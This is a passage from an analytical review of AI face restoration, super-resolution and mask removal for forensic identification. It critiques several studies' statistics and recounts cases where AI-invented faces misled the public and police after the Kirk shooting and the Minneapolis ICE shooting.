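This makes the output follow the instruction more closely, but an instruction to preserve identity can't supply the person's features that blur has removed.

Ugail and colleagues report selecting two photographs of each of 3,000 people from Labelled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of news photographs. They damaged one photograph of each person in seven ways, restored it, and compared it with the other photograph using ArcFace. They counted a similarity above 75% as recognition.

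| Damage | How the team imitated it | Recognised before | Recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 100% | 100% |
| Colour clipping | Shifting each colour by 15 to 35 levels | 85.7% | 100% |
| Screen recapture | Adding grid patterns and reflections, as in a photo of a screen | 33.3% | 95.2% |
| Motion blur | Smearing the picture over 8 to 20 pixels | 9.5% | 85.7% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Replacing 0.8% to 2% of pixels | 9.5% | 81.0% |
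| Gaussian blur | Spreading each pixel over its neighbours | 4.8% | 90.5% |
| Repeated JPEG compression | Saving four to eight times at low quality | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| Shrinking and enlarging | Shrinking three to six times, then interpolating | 0.0% | 71.4% |
| Reported average | n/a | 29.1% | 84.5% |

### Checking the table

The reported averages include the undamaged photographs, which scored 100% before and after restoration. Excluding them makes the gain slightly larger, with recognition rising from 21.1% to 82.3%. The reported "before" average of 29.1% is also slightly wrong, because the eight rates in that column average 31.0%.

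A more serious problem is that every rate for a type of damage is a multiple of 1/21, after rounding. For example, 4.8% is 1/21, 52.4% is 11/21 and 71.4% is 15/21. With 3,000 people per category, a rate could take any value to one decimal place, and only about one in 50 of those values is a multiple of 1/21. Four of the 16 rates are 0% or 100%, which a sample of any size can produce. If the other 12 had fallen at random, the chance of all of them being multiples of 1/21 would be less than one in 10²⁰.

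The simplest explanation is that the rates come from 21 photographs per category. That doesn't mean anyone invented the results, or that restoration failed. For Gaussian blur, recognition would have risen from 1 face in 21 to 19, which is too large a change to be chance. But the rates would be much less precise than they appear. A result of 15 in 21 is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 86%, whereas a sample of 3,000 people would narrow it to within two percentage points. The reported margin of error for the average gain, 1.3 points, would be several times too small.

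The sample can't have included two different photographs of each of 3,000 people, as described, because LFW contains two or more photographs of only 1,680 people.

The 75% threshold is also puzzling. Cooper and Farid found an average ArcFace similarity of 0.71 between two good photographs of the same person, so a threshold of 0.75 should reject many true pairs, yet every undamaged pair passed. The 75% may refer to a rescaled score. If the threshold really was 0.75, that would help explain why ArcFace recognised none of the shrunken faces, although it was right on 95.3% of Merino's pairs with only 10 pixels between the pupils. A lower threshold might then have matched many of the faces without restoration.

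Lowering a threshold also makes the system accept more pairs of different people, so an evaluation should include the false match rate, the share of such pairs that are accepted. Ugail and colleagues give only the precision, the share of accepted matches that were correct, which rose from 87.6% to 98.1%. The rise is encouraging, but precision depends on how many different-person pairs were in the test, which they don't report. With equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, a recognition rate of 84.5% and a precision of 98.1% would imply a false match rate of about 1.6%, or about 16,000 false matches in a search of a million faces. With ten times as many different-person pairs, the same results would imply a rate of only 0.16%.

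The choice of faces may also have helped. LFW mostly shows public figures, and a general-purpose image model may have learned some of their faces from pictures on the web. It could then reproduce a public figure's real features from a blurred photograph, but not those of an unknown suspect.

Ugail and colleagues acknowledge that real footage combines several kinds of damage and that they tested only one recognition system. They call for tests on real forensic images, but still conclude that restoration is critical for practical forensic use. Their experiment can't support that conclusion because it lacks real footage and a false match rate.

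### Faces that were small when the camera captured them

*Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, a 2026 study from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, tested super-resolution on TinyFace, a collection of faces originally captured at low resolution, with a gallery of about 157,000 pictures. The researchers used the compact S and larger base versions of EdgeFace, a recognition system designed for small devices.

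They compared super-resolution with the direct-feed baseline, for which they only aligned and resized each small face before giving it to EdgeFace.

Their super-resolution network starts with a face of 32 by 32 pixels, doubles its width and height twice, and trims the result to the 112 by 112 pixels that EdgeFace expects. They trained it on sharp photographs and artificially damaged copies, using a loss that penalises changes to both the picture and the identity:

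loss = ℓ₁(SR(x), y) + λ × (1 − cos(φ(SR(x)), φ(y)))

Here x is the damaged face, SR(x) the enlarged version and y the sharp original. The first term, ℓ₁, measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between SR(x) and y. The second term compares their EdgeFace embeddings, computed by φ. It is zero when the embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they move apart. λ sets how much identity counts relative to the pixels, so a similarity of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.2 × λ.

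In a second stage, the researchers added a small network called a prepended domain transformer (PDT), which adjusts the enlarged face before it reaches EdgeFace. They left EdgeFace unchanged and trained the other two networks together to bring the embeddings of sharp and small pictures of the same person closer and to push those of different people apart.

They scored the searches by mean average precision, which is higher when a system places all of a person's pictures near the top of the list. If a person's two gallery pictures are ranked first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 for the first picture and 2/4 for the second, which averages 0.75. The final score is the mean over all the probes, written here as a percentage.

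| Recognition system | Treatment of the small face | Mean average precision | True mate ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeFace-base | Direct feed | 65.12 | 71.08% |
| EdgeFace-base | Larger super-resolution network and PDT | 57.53 | 64.70% |
| EdgeFace-base | Smaller super-resolution network and PDT | 56.64 | 63.95% |
| EdgeFace-base | Smaller super-resolution network alone | 43.48 | 52.23% |
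| EdgeFace-S | Direct feed | 52.55 | 59.66% |
| EdgeFace-S | Smaller super-resolution network alone | 35.82 | 44.02% |

Super-resolution alone lowered EdgeFace-base's score by more than 21 points. The second stage of training recovered over half of that drop, but even the best combination scored 7.6 points below the direct feed. It fell short even though the network was trained to preserve EdgeFace's own embeddings, which should have given it an advantage. An identity term in the loss function therefore doesn't guarantee that a restorer will preserve identity in real images.

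The study doesn't directly refute the results from Bradford and Dubai, because its larger super-resolution network has about 6.5 million parameters, while Flux.1 Kontext has about 12 billion. A direct test would require running the Flux pipeline on TinyFace and comparing the results with those from feeding the unrestored images straight to the recognizer.

### Why success on synthetic images doesn't carry over

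The Idiap researchers also tried leaving the probes unchanged and retraining EdgeFace-S on face photographs that they had shrunk to different sizes and enlarged again by interpolation. They tested the retrained systems on shrunken photographs from three standard collections, including LFW, and on TinyFace. For TinyFace, they aligned the faces in two ways, with a learned aligner and with simpler padded crops.

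| Size of training faces | Synthetic tests, accuracy | TinyFace, learned aligner | TinyFace, padded crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 78.85% | 52.55 | 47.24 |
| 56 pixels | 80.25% | 54.68 | 49.31 |
| 28 pixels | 80.74% | 49.31 | 48.51 |
| 14 pixels | 79.67% | n/a | 45.67 |

Training at 28 pixels gave the best result on the synthetic tests but the worst on TinyFace with the learned aligner, below even the system trained only on full-size faces. With padded crops, the 28-pixel system beat the full-size one, and training at 14 pixels did worst. With both aligners, the best setting on synthetic images wasn't the best on real ones, so an agency that chose its system from the synthetic results would not have picked the best one for real images.

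Replacing padded crops with the learned aligner raised the score of the system trained on full-size faces by 5.3 points, more than twice the best gain from retraining. In real footage, a program may misplace the eyes and mouth before restoration begins. Tests on shrunken photographs can miss this problem if researchers align the faces before shrinking them.

More elaborate training didn't solve the problem. The researchers used knowledge distillation to train a system on small faces to reproduce the embeddings that another system produced from the sharp originals. This gave the largest gains on synthetic faces, but on TinyFace it did no better than ordinary retraining. Another version, trained on more realistic damage with random blur, noise and compression, scored 53.74, which beat the direct feed but not the simple 56-pixel training. Idiap suggests in a summary of the study that mild degradation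 works better because it keeps the system closer to real low-resolution images.

The researchers then checked whether retraining made errors fairer, using Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a test set with African, Asian, Indian and white faces. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is zero when all four groups have the same false match rate. These are the results for faces shrunk to 28 pixels:

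| Size of training faces | African | Asian | Indian | White | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 0.33% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.00% | 0.42 |
| 56 pixels | 0.60% | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.00% | 0.45 |
| 28 pixels | 0.64% | 0.43% | 0.40% | 0.03% | 0.31 |

The 28-pixel system made more false matches in every group, even though it looks fairest by the Gini index. The rates became more equal because those for Asian and Indian faces rose faster than the rate for African faces. A fairness index should therefore always appear with the error rates used to calculate it. The error counts are also small because each group had only about 3,000 comparisons between different people, so 0.33% is about ten errors and 0.03% is about one. Across the other test sizes, retraining sometimes raised the index and sometimes lowered it.

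The test used artificially shrunken photographs and did not involve the super-resolution network, so it leaves open how restoration affects these gaps.

### Larger restorers on CCTV footage

Das, Yadav and colleagues (2026) come closer to the missing comparison in *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* by testing full-size restorers on real camera footage. They recorded people indoors with a ceiling-mounted security camera and separately took good photographs of them. The footage includes motion blur, caps, lowered heads and faces half hidden by doors. Their face detector sometimes mistook hands and toes for faces.

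The test set held 1,581 camera images of 130 people. Without restoration, a recognition system matched each image to the most similar good photograph and was right 62.6% of the time. Das and colleagues then tested two diffusion restorers, PiSA-SR and TSD-SR, and two codebook restorers, CodeFormer and RestoreFormer++. They used each one as released, after further training on artificially damaged photographs, and after further training on real camera images.

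| Restorer | As released | Trained further on artificial damage | Trained further on camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiSA-SR | 64.8% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| TSD-SR | 64.5% | 70.1% | 33.3% |
| CodeFormer | 57.7% | 59.2% | 40.2% |
| RestoreFormer++ | 59.5% | 67.5% | 62.8% |

As released, the diffusion restorers gained about two percentage points and the codebook restorers lost three to five. The gains amount to roughly 30 images, and many images show the same people, so the gains could easily be due to chance. Ugail and colleagues report a much larger gain of 55 points, though with different restorers and recognition systems.

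The gains after further training on artificial damage are larger, up to 7.5 points for TSD-SR, but the training and test sets seem to share people. Das and colleagues say they separated the sets by identity, and the whole collection contains 223 people. With 130 in the test set, that should leave 93 for training, yet the training images fill 223 folders. The image counts of the two sets also add up to the full collection, so the researchers seem to have divided each person's images between the sets. If so, the restorers had trained on good photographs of the people they later restored, and they could have improved by learning those faces, which wouldn't help an investigator with an unknown suspect.

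Training restorers on real camera images gave much worse results. After PiSA-SR was trained this way, face recognition identified almost nobody from its output. A camera image and a separate portrait of the same person don't line up pixel by pixel, because the pose, expression and lighting differ. A restorer trained to turn one into the other has to learn those changes as well as how to remove blur.

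Das and colleagues call enhancement a necessary step for live recognition, but CodeFormer lowered accuracy as released, and accuracy stayed below the baseline after further training. They leave false match rates to future work. In their live demonstration, the system named three of four people correctly, with similarity scores between 0.64 and 0.66. It gave the fourth the wrong name, with a score of 0.41. A threshold between these scores would have rejected the wrong match, but a system that always displays the nearest face would present it as an identification.

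### Combining several images of the same person

A restoration program has to invent less detail if it can use several images from the same footage. In *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models*, dos Santos, Laroca and colleagues (2026) do this with FASR++, which combines the embeddings of the images and uses the result to guide the restoration of one of them.

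A recognition system called AdaFace first turns each small face into an embedding of 512 numbers. FASR++ merges the embeddings in pairs:

merged embedding = (F₁ + F₂) / 2 + δ(F₁, F₂)

F₁ and F₂ are the embeddings of two images. Their average keeps what the images have in common and reduces noise that differs between them. A trained network supplies the correction δ, which moves the average towards the embedding that sharp photographs of the person would give. The program averages the merged pairs and gives the result and one of the small images to a diffusion model. The model produces two restored faces, and the program averages them to reduce random differences.

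The correction raised the average similarity between the merged embedding and a sharp gallery photograph from 0.162 to 0.350. The researchers then tested recognition on the restored faces of 500 people from the celebrity dataset CelebA and 90 from the surveillance dataset Quis-Campi. The table shows how often AdaFace ranked the right person first.

| Image given to AdaFace | CelebA | Quis-Campi |
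|---|---|---|
| Small face, enlarged by interpolation | 11.8% | 31.1% |
| GFPGAN | 19.8% | 17.8% |
| SR3 | 44.6% | 46.0% |
| FASR++ | 59.6% | 52.2% |

These gains are large, but the researchers shrank the Quis-Campi pictures by computer, so the test did not use native low-resolution images. FASR++ had been trained on pictures shrunk in the same way. GFPGAN, which was trained on a different mixture of damage, lowered recognition on Quis-Campi by 13 points. A restorer may therefore do well mainly when the test damage resembles its training damage. The scoring may also have favoured FASR++, because AdaFace both guided it and scored its output.

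Most of the improvement on Quis-Campi came with SR3, which used one image and gained 15 points over interpolation. FASR++ used several images and added another six points. The extra images helped more on CelebA, where FASR++ usually had more than eight per person, compared with five on Quis-Campi.

It would be simpler to search the gallery with the merged embedding itself, without generating a face. That search would be the right baseline here, just as the direct feed is for a single image. Dos Santos and colleagues report the embedding's average similarity to the true mate, but not how often a search with it ranks that person first, so it is unclear whether the restored picture adds anything.

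Hwang, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Collaborative Feature Aggregation for Face Super-Resolution and Robust Re-Identification*, combine ArcFace embeddings in a similar way. Using two images instead of one raised the average similarity between the restored face and the true photograph from 0.674 to 0.792. ArcFace again both guided the restoration and scored the result. The researchers also restored real surveillance faces, but they show only pictures of the results and report no measure of whether the faces still resemble the right people.

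Some methods described as preserving identity are published without a face recognition test. *SwinIFS* (Kauser, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) gives its network the positions of the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth to keep these features in place, but reports only PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS scores on artificially shrunken celebrity photographs.

### Why a suspect's own photographs make a match circular

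Photographs taken on other occasions can guide restoration too. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) take this approach further than most with IDFSR, a program described in *Personalized Face Super-Resolution with Identity Decoupling and Fitting*.

IDFSR first covers only the face in the small image, because its developers consider the remaining traces of identity unreliable. It then warps the face from a reference photograph of the person to fit the position of the covered one, which gives the diffusion model a guide to pose and general appearance. An embedding specifies whose face the model should draw. The developers fine-tune only this embedding, using more photographs of the person. About five are enough, and the fine-tuning takes about 20 minutes.

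In a test with 16-fold enlargement, recognition software accepted 89.6% of IDFSR's outputs as the person in the true photograph, compared with 50.3% for CodeFormer, which had no reference photographs. IDFSR was less successful with facial expressions, which changed with the reference photograph, so someone frowning in the true photograph might be smiling in the output.

These scores come from tests in which the reference photographs showed the right person. In an investigation, that still has to be established. If a detective supplies photographs of a suspect, IDFSR will draw the suspect's face in place of the culprit's. A recognition system may then report a strong match, but it is comparing the suspect with an image made from the suspect's own photographs.

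Yang and colleagues, who developed the program, showed this in their own experiment. They fitted the identity embedding to one person and used it to restore small pictures of other people. The restored faces took on features of the first person, while the background and general style stayed the same. The team presents this as evidence that the program can separate identity from the rest of the image, which is a reasonable aim for photo editing. In identification, however, an innocent person's features can appear on a culprit's restored face. The results are only pictures, so they don't measure how often a recognition system would accept the wrong person.

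Guiding the restoration with the suspect's photographs could make a match worthless as evidence, even though the picture looks more like the suspect. Suppose that, without those photographs, a recognition system accepts 80% of restored faces when they show the suspect and 1% when they show someone else. A match is then 80 times as probable if the suspect is the person in the footage, which is a likelihood ratio of 80. If using the photographs raises both rates to 95%, a match is equally probable either way, and the ratio falls to 1.

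Programs that keep the small face visible, such as Niu and colleagues' IConFace, can have the same circularity in a weaker form. FASR++ avoids it as long as all its images come from the footage and show the same person. Adding a photograph from a suspect's social media account would reintroduce it.

An investigator could in principle use reference photographs fairly by treating the suspect as one candidate among many. The program would restore the face separately with each person's photographs, for the suspect and for, say, 100 people who look similar. The investigator would then shrink every result and check whether the suspect's version fits the original pixels better than the others do. IDFSR isn't suited to this because it discards the face's pixels before it starts. A recognition program can compare the original face directly with the same 101 people, without a restored portrait.

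## AI-enhanced suspects online: the Charlie Kirk shooting and the masked agent in Minneapolis

Members of the public who sharpen a picture of a wanted person don't know whose face it is, unlike researchers testing a restoration program. In two American cases, they spread invented faces to large audiences before anyone could check them. In the Kirk case, the face made some people doubt that the police had arrested the right man. In the Minneapolis case, it circulated with a name shared by two men who had nothing to do with the event.

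### The sharpened suspect in Utah

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. The next day the FBI posted two blurry photographs of a "person of interest" on X. Peters (2025) reported in The Verge that sharpened versions appeared in the replies almost immediately, some apparently made with X's built-in chatbot, Grok, and others with tools such as ChatGPT.

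According to DW's *Fact check* (2025), only one of the six security camera images the FBI released before the arrest showed the suspect's face from the front, and in it he wore a cap and sunglasses. AI-sharpened versions of the face differed widely. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* describes a Grok output that looked like Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, and CBS News found an enhanced picture of a man who seemed much older than the 22-year-old police later arrested.

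The tools also damaged details that the camera had recorded. The man's shirt showed a US flag with what appeared to be an eagle, which Grok turned into a white patch of random shapes. In another altered picture his shoelaces were black, although they appeared white in the FBI's photograph. Somebody who knew the shirt or the shoes might have recognised them in the blurry original but not in the sharpened version, just as viewers could recognise Obama only in the pixelated picture.

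The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted one of the watermarked Grok pictures on Facebook and called it a "much clearer image of the suspect". The picture showed a watch that the man wasn't wearing in the FBI's photographs and a meaningless symbol on his cap. FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* reports that users shared the post more than 1,000 times. The office later added a warning that AI enhancement might distort the glasses and shirt and make the skin look waxy, but refused to delete the picture. The more serious problem was that the mouth and chin might not be the suspect's.

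Some pictures also looked more credible because they appeared with details from real organisations. Several carried the FOX 13 watermark, presumably because users had uploaded a frame from the station's coverage. Lead Stories (2025), a fact-checking site, examined a sharp video that a user had posted alongside the FBI's tip line number. The user admitted that the video came from generative AI tools.

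Police arrested Tyler Robinson, and on 12 September the authorities released his mugshot. Social media users compared it with the AI faces and concluded that the FBI had the wrong man. One TikTok user said the mouth, chin, nose and lips were all different. DW found similar posts about the ears and facial structure. The claim also reached Facebook. *Charlie Kirk shooting sparks wave of online falsehoods*, by the Australian news agency AAP, traced it to AI-edited pictures from X.

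These users were comparing one feature at a time, as forensic examiners do. But Grok could easily have drawn the wrong chin whether or not the man on the stairs was Robinson, so the comparison was worthless whatever a court decides. Prosecutors charged Robinson with aggravated murder, and AAP later noted that he had not yet entered a plea or received a trial date.

An invented face can also do harm while the police are still searching. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief in California, told FOX 13 that such pictures could lead to false tips that waste the FBI's time. He also worried that people who suspected the right man might not call because the man didn't look like the picture they had seen most often. Bueermann was describing risks rather than documented cases, though the second would be hard to document because there is no record of calls people decide not to make.

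CBS News also counted ten Grok posts that misidentified the suspect before authorities named Robinson. *Computer, Enhance*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, describes these as ten faces that Grok generated. CBS treats the misidentifications and the enhanced photographs as separate problems, so the figure doesn't measure how often enhancement went wrong.

Similar doubts arose over a video of Ghislaine Maxwell, the convicted associate of Jeffrey Epstein. People used AI to enlarge a frame from a distant, low-quality recording of her deposition and claimed that the facial structure proved it was someone else. In *AI Enhancement Isn’t Assistance—It’s Reconstruction, And That Changes Everything*, anlen and Cizek report that Hany Farid, the Berkeley researcher behind the lineup tests, attributed the differences to invented detail and optical distortion. Lenses and viewing distance change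 the apparent shape of a face even in an untouched photograph, so a mismatch between two pictures is already weak evidence, and enhancement makes it weaker.

### The unmasked agent in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026, a masked Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good, aged 37, as she started to drive away from agents in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting. X users uploaded frames from the video and asked Grok to remove the agent's mask. By that evening, people were sharing images of an apparently unmasked man in the same uniform and asking others to identify him.

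Lead Stories (2026) found no recording of the agent without a mask before or after the shooting, so viewers could not compare the picture with his real face. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes several versions. In one, the man pointed with one hand and held a phone in the other, while in others he smiled or had both hands on the phone. The tools had evidently redrawn more than the area behind the mask.

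The name Steve Grove soon spread with the picture. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that at least two men with that name became targets of public anger. One was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, the main newspaper in Minneapolis. The newspaper said it believed it was facing a coordinated disinformation campaign. The other, Steven Grove, owned a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and had never been to Minnesota. Hostile messages filled his Facebook page. Meta then removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal.

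No one has established where the name Grove came from, or whether the AI face led people to it. Gizmodo suggests that the rumour may have begun with the publisher, who was a known figure in Minneapolis. Tuquero notes that the gun shop owner resembled the man in the AI pictures. People may have started from the face and found Grove, or they may have started from the name, looked it up and found a man who seemed to fit.

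The second route needs only a modest coincidence. Suppose that one man in 20 looks roughly like the generated face, and that 30 men who share the rumoured name have photographs online. The chance that at least one of them fits is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. His resemblance would seem to confirm the rumour, even though a random name would usually have produced a match too. Such coincidences may be more likely with generated faces, which Dunn and colleagues found to be more average than real ones.

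The Star Tribune, NPR and other news organisations identified the agent as Jonathan Ross without relying on his face. Vice President JD Vance had said that a car had dragged the same agent in June, and the details matched a federal court filing that named Ross. The Department of Homeland Security declined to confirm the name.

In February 2026 the FBI released doorbell camera footage of an armed figure in a ski mask at the home of Nancy Guthrie, an 84-year-old woman who had disappeared near Tucson, Arizona. *Computer, Enhance* reports that X users again asked Grok to remove the mask, and that one of them called the result "better than nothing". The Minneapolis case is a good reason to disagree, because the original image of a masked man could not have made the gun shop owner look guilty, as the AI-generated face did.

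### Removing a mask and sharpening a face

Grok used super-resolution on the image of the suspect in the Kirk shooting, sharpening an area that the camera had recorded badly. To remove the agent's mask in Minneapolis, it filled in an area that the camera hadn't recorded, a process researchers call inpainting.

When a program sharpens a blurred face, the recorded pixels still limit the result. The program can't turn a dark beard into a bare, pale chin without either failing the downscaling check or assuming different lighting. Where a mask covers the face, the pixels record the colour of the cloth. They may give some indication of nose length or jaw width, but they don't limit how the program draws a beard, the lips or a scar. The downscaling check can't be used there either, because an output with the mask removed is supposed to differ from the input.

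The visible part of a masked face can be much better evidence than any part of a blurred one. A sharp photograph shows the real eyes, eyebrows and forehead, and a program could leave those pixels unchanged. General-purpose chatbots don't reliably do so, as the altered hands in the Minneapolis pictures show. The FBI's stills were blurry, and sunglasses also hid the eyes.

In both operations, a model adds features that commonly go with the parts it has, and draws them as sharply as the rest. Eric Yang, the chief executive of Topaz Labs, which sells enhancement software, told anlen and Cizek that such tools synthesise detail rather than find it, and advised caution with forensic material. Farid told NPR, when discussing the Minneapolis picture, that an enhanced face may be clear but "devoid of reality" as a means of identification.

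### How close the unmasked faces come

Farid and Emily Cooper then tested whether a face recognition system could match faces unmasked by commercial AI tools to the right people (Cooper and Farid, 2026, *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*). They first published the results in March 2026 and revised them in December. The experiment used 400 faces and three chatbots (ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok), though Grok processed only 80 of the faces. ArcFace then scored how similar each reconstruction was to the real person. The table compares the average scores with those for ordinary photographs.

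| Faces compared | Average ArcFace similarity |
|---|---|
| Two good photographs of the same person | 0.71 |
| Gemini's reconstruction and the real person | 0.52 |
| Grok's reconstruction and the real person | 0.51 |
| ChatGPT's reconstruction and the real person | 0.34 |
| Two celebrities who look alike | 0.15 |
| Two different people | 0.04 |

The reconstructions clearly resembled the real people more than random faces would. Gemini's average score lies about 72% of the way from the score for different people to the score for the same person, and ChatGPT's about 45%. Much of this likeness probably comes from the upper part of the face, which a mask leaves visible. That part also gives clues to a person's age, sex and ancestry, which a model can use to generate a plausible mouth and chin.

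A similarity of 0.34 corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees between embeddings. This is almost exactly the average that Wang and colleagues measured for PULSE, although they tested different faces and a different kind of image damage.

A search picks out the most similar strangers in the gallery, not average ones, so a mid-range score such as 0.34 or 0.52 is weaker evidence than it seems beside the 0.04 for different people. If one stranger in a million scored 0.40 or more against a reconstruction, a search of a gallery the size of Michigan's would rank about 50 strangers above a true mate that scored 0.34.

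With a strict threshold, the system would make the opposite mistake. If it accepted only scores above 0.6, which good photographs of the same person usually reach, it would reject the average reconstruction from all three chatbots. An investigator might then rule out the right person because a chatbot generated the wrong chin.

The scores are more encouraging when there are few candidates. If records showed that one of 20 agents had fired, a reconstruction that scored 0.52 against the right one would probably rank him first, because few of the other 19 would score close to that. To show that unmasking helped, the reconstruction would have to do better than the masked photograph itself, the equivalent of the direct-feed baseline, preferably run through a recognition system trained on masked faces.

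The people who shared the Minneapolis picture judged the likeness by eye, which is a different test from comparing faces with a recognition system. Magazine readers can find celebrity lookalikes nearly identical even though the pairs average only 0.15 on ArcFace. Somebody can therefore look convincingly like a generated face without coming close to a match in a recognition system. The real agent might score higher than Steven Grove and still look less like the picture.

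### A hundred versions of one senator

Cooper and Farid also tested unmasking on photographs of US senators. They generated 100 reconstructions of one senator's face, and their similarity to the real face ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would have accepted some of these reconstructions and rejected others, although they all showed the same senator. A user who generates only one reconstruction can't know whether it is one of the better ones.

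Running the tool again and choosing the best result doesn't solve the problem, because choosing the most accurate face requires knowing the real one. Many X users made their own versions of the agent. The versions that spread furthest were presumably those that looked most convincing or best fitted what people already believed about him.

Unlike the near-identical faces from SR3, such varied outputs at least show the user that the input does not determine the face. Senators may also be an easy case, because a chatbot may already have learned their faces, just as the image editor that Ugail and colleagues tested may have learned those of public figures.

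The experiment supports no firm conclusion about race or gender. The first version of the paper reported differences between groups, but the printed race differences seem to come from a misplaced decimal point. The December version keeps the main averages and the 100 reconstructions but leaves out the race and gender results and the comparison with celebrity lookalikes. Because restoration programs treat faces of different races so differently, somebody should measure these gaps again with enough faces in each group.

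The revised paper covers the same three models as the first, so it does not cover image models released since. A newer model may well draw more natural faces and make better use of the eyes and forehead, which would raise the average score. More natural pictures could also do more harm, because they might lack errors like the distorted flag and the extra watch, which helped fact-checkers recognise the Utah picture as a fake.

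A frame from a bystander's video is probably harder to reconstruct from than a good portrait, so the scores may overstate how well Grok did in Minneapolis. They also don't apply directly to the Utah stills, where the face was blurry and sunglasses covered the part that a mask leaves visible.

### Publicity pictures that the police altered themselves

The Utah sheriff's office had shared a picture from the internet. Other police departments have used AI on their own images, usually to make a public notice clearer.

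In League City, Texas, officers arrested a woman accused of organised retail theft, and her booking photograph was blurry. Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny* reports that they sharpened it with a design platform's AI features before sending it to the press and posting it on social media. The department said it had not meant to change her appearance and had no formal policy on AI. Officers already knew whom they had arrested, so the edit played no part in identifying her, but it could still mislead witnesses or make a woman with a similar face a target. If an edited mugshot replaced the original in a recognition gallery, later searches would compare suspects with invented detail. The department also plans to make sure that booking photographs are clear when officers take them, which is a better remedy than editing them afterwards.

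Police in Goodyear, Arizona, published realistic portraits of suspects without a photograph to work from. According to PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects*, an officer, Mike Bonasera, makes a basic sketch from a witness's account and uses ChatGPT to turn it into a lifelike face, while the witness asks for changes. The department used the method after an attempted kidnapping and again after a shooting. The second picture carried a disclaimer that it did not depict a real person.

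Bonasera argues that people ignore pencil drawings, and reports a surge of tips after the first portrait. The extra tips were not necessarily useful, and neither case had led to an arrest when PetaPixel reported on them. Bonasera had also run old sketches through ChatGPT and found that the results closely resembled the suspects police later identified. This is worth following up, but he already knew what those suspects looked like. It would be better to have people who don't know the answer pick each suspect from a set of similar faces, once using the sketch and once using the portrait.

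A pencil sketch has the advantage that viewers can see it is only a rough likeness, whereas a lifelike portrait shows pores and wrinkles that no witness described. Bueermann rejected the comparison between sketches and AI pictures when FOX 13 raised it about the Utah case. Goodyear's portraits are more defensible than the Utah picture in one respect, because the witness has seen the suspect and can correct the face.

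In September 2026 the sheriff of Martin County, North Carolina, announced that the office would stop enhancing suspect photographs with AI. The sheriff also withdrew an AI-altered image that the office had posted to help identify people connected with a break-in at a motor speedway (Weston, 2026, *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*). Earlier, in June, the Vancouver police in Canada deleted and replaced a picture of seized drugs and cash that they had posted with a "made with AI" label (Steacy, 2026, *Vancouver police explain ‘made with AI’ image of seized drugs, cash*).

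The easiest error to check came from police in Auckland, New Zealand. In September 2026 they posted a photograph of a recovered bass guitar, describing it as a stolen Fender worth 4,299 New Zealand dollars. Commenters pointed out that the guitar in the picture had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and was worth about $600. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), which draws on reporting by the broadcaster RNZ, explains that a staff member had used AI to improve the picture because the bass looked too blurry, against the police's own policy. The tool had put the wrong brand name on the guitar. The manager of the music shop in the photograph knew the real instrument and could confirm at once that it was a Fender. If the guitar had still been missing, the altered picture would have had people looking for a Squier.

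## Licence plates and other objects

Licence plates are easier to identify than faces because they use a known alphabet in a fixed layout. *Learning to Decipher License Plates in Severely Degraded Images* (Kaiser, Schirrmacher and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules for ordinary Czech plates. The first character is a digit from 1 to 9, the second is one of 14 letters, the third is one of 32 letters and digits, and the last four are digits. That allows 9 × 14 × 32 × 10,000 plates, or about 40 million, so 26 yes-or-no answers would be enough to single out any one of them. Seven unrestricted letters and digits would allow about 78 billion plates.

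Investigators can also check a plate reading against a vehicle register, which shows whether the plate exists and what kind of car it belongs to. No similar record exists for checking a restored facial feature. For researchers, a car that is too far away to read in one frame may drive up to the camera a few seconds later, so the same video supplies both a native low-resolution image and the ground truth. But even a correct reading identifies only the vehicle, not the driver.

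### Reading a plate without drawing it

An investigator can sharpen the image of a plate so that a person or program can read it, or have a network read the low-resolution image directly and give a probability for each possible character. *Deciphering Severely Degraded License Plates* (Agarwal, Tran and colleagues, 2017) uses direct reading because forensic images are often only about 20 pixels wide, too small for even advanced super-resolution to extract anything useful. Its network handled only six-character plates. *Forensic Reconstruction of Severely Degraded License Plates* (Lorch, Agarwal and Farid, 2019) extends the method to plates with five to seven characters.

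The investigator first crops the image to the plate and corrects the perspective. The network then converts the image into a list of features, such as edges and corners, and passes it to seven output layers, one for each position on the plate. Each layer gives 37 scores, for the 26 letters, the 10 digits and an empty position. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

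probability of character i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of character i, and the sum runs over all 37 scores. If B scores 2.0 and 8 scores 1.8, and all the others score far lower, the probability is about 55% for B and about 45% for 8.

Lorch and colleagues tested the network on 1,000 photographs of real plates after shrinking the images and adding artificial noise. The table shows how often the network ranked the right character first and how often it ranked it in the top five.

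| Plate width | Little noise: first choice | Little noise: top five | Moderate noise: first choice | Moderate noise: top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 pixels | 96.2% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 99.6% |
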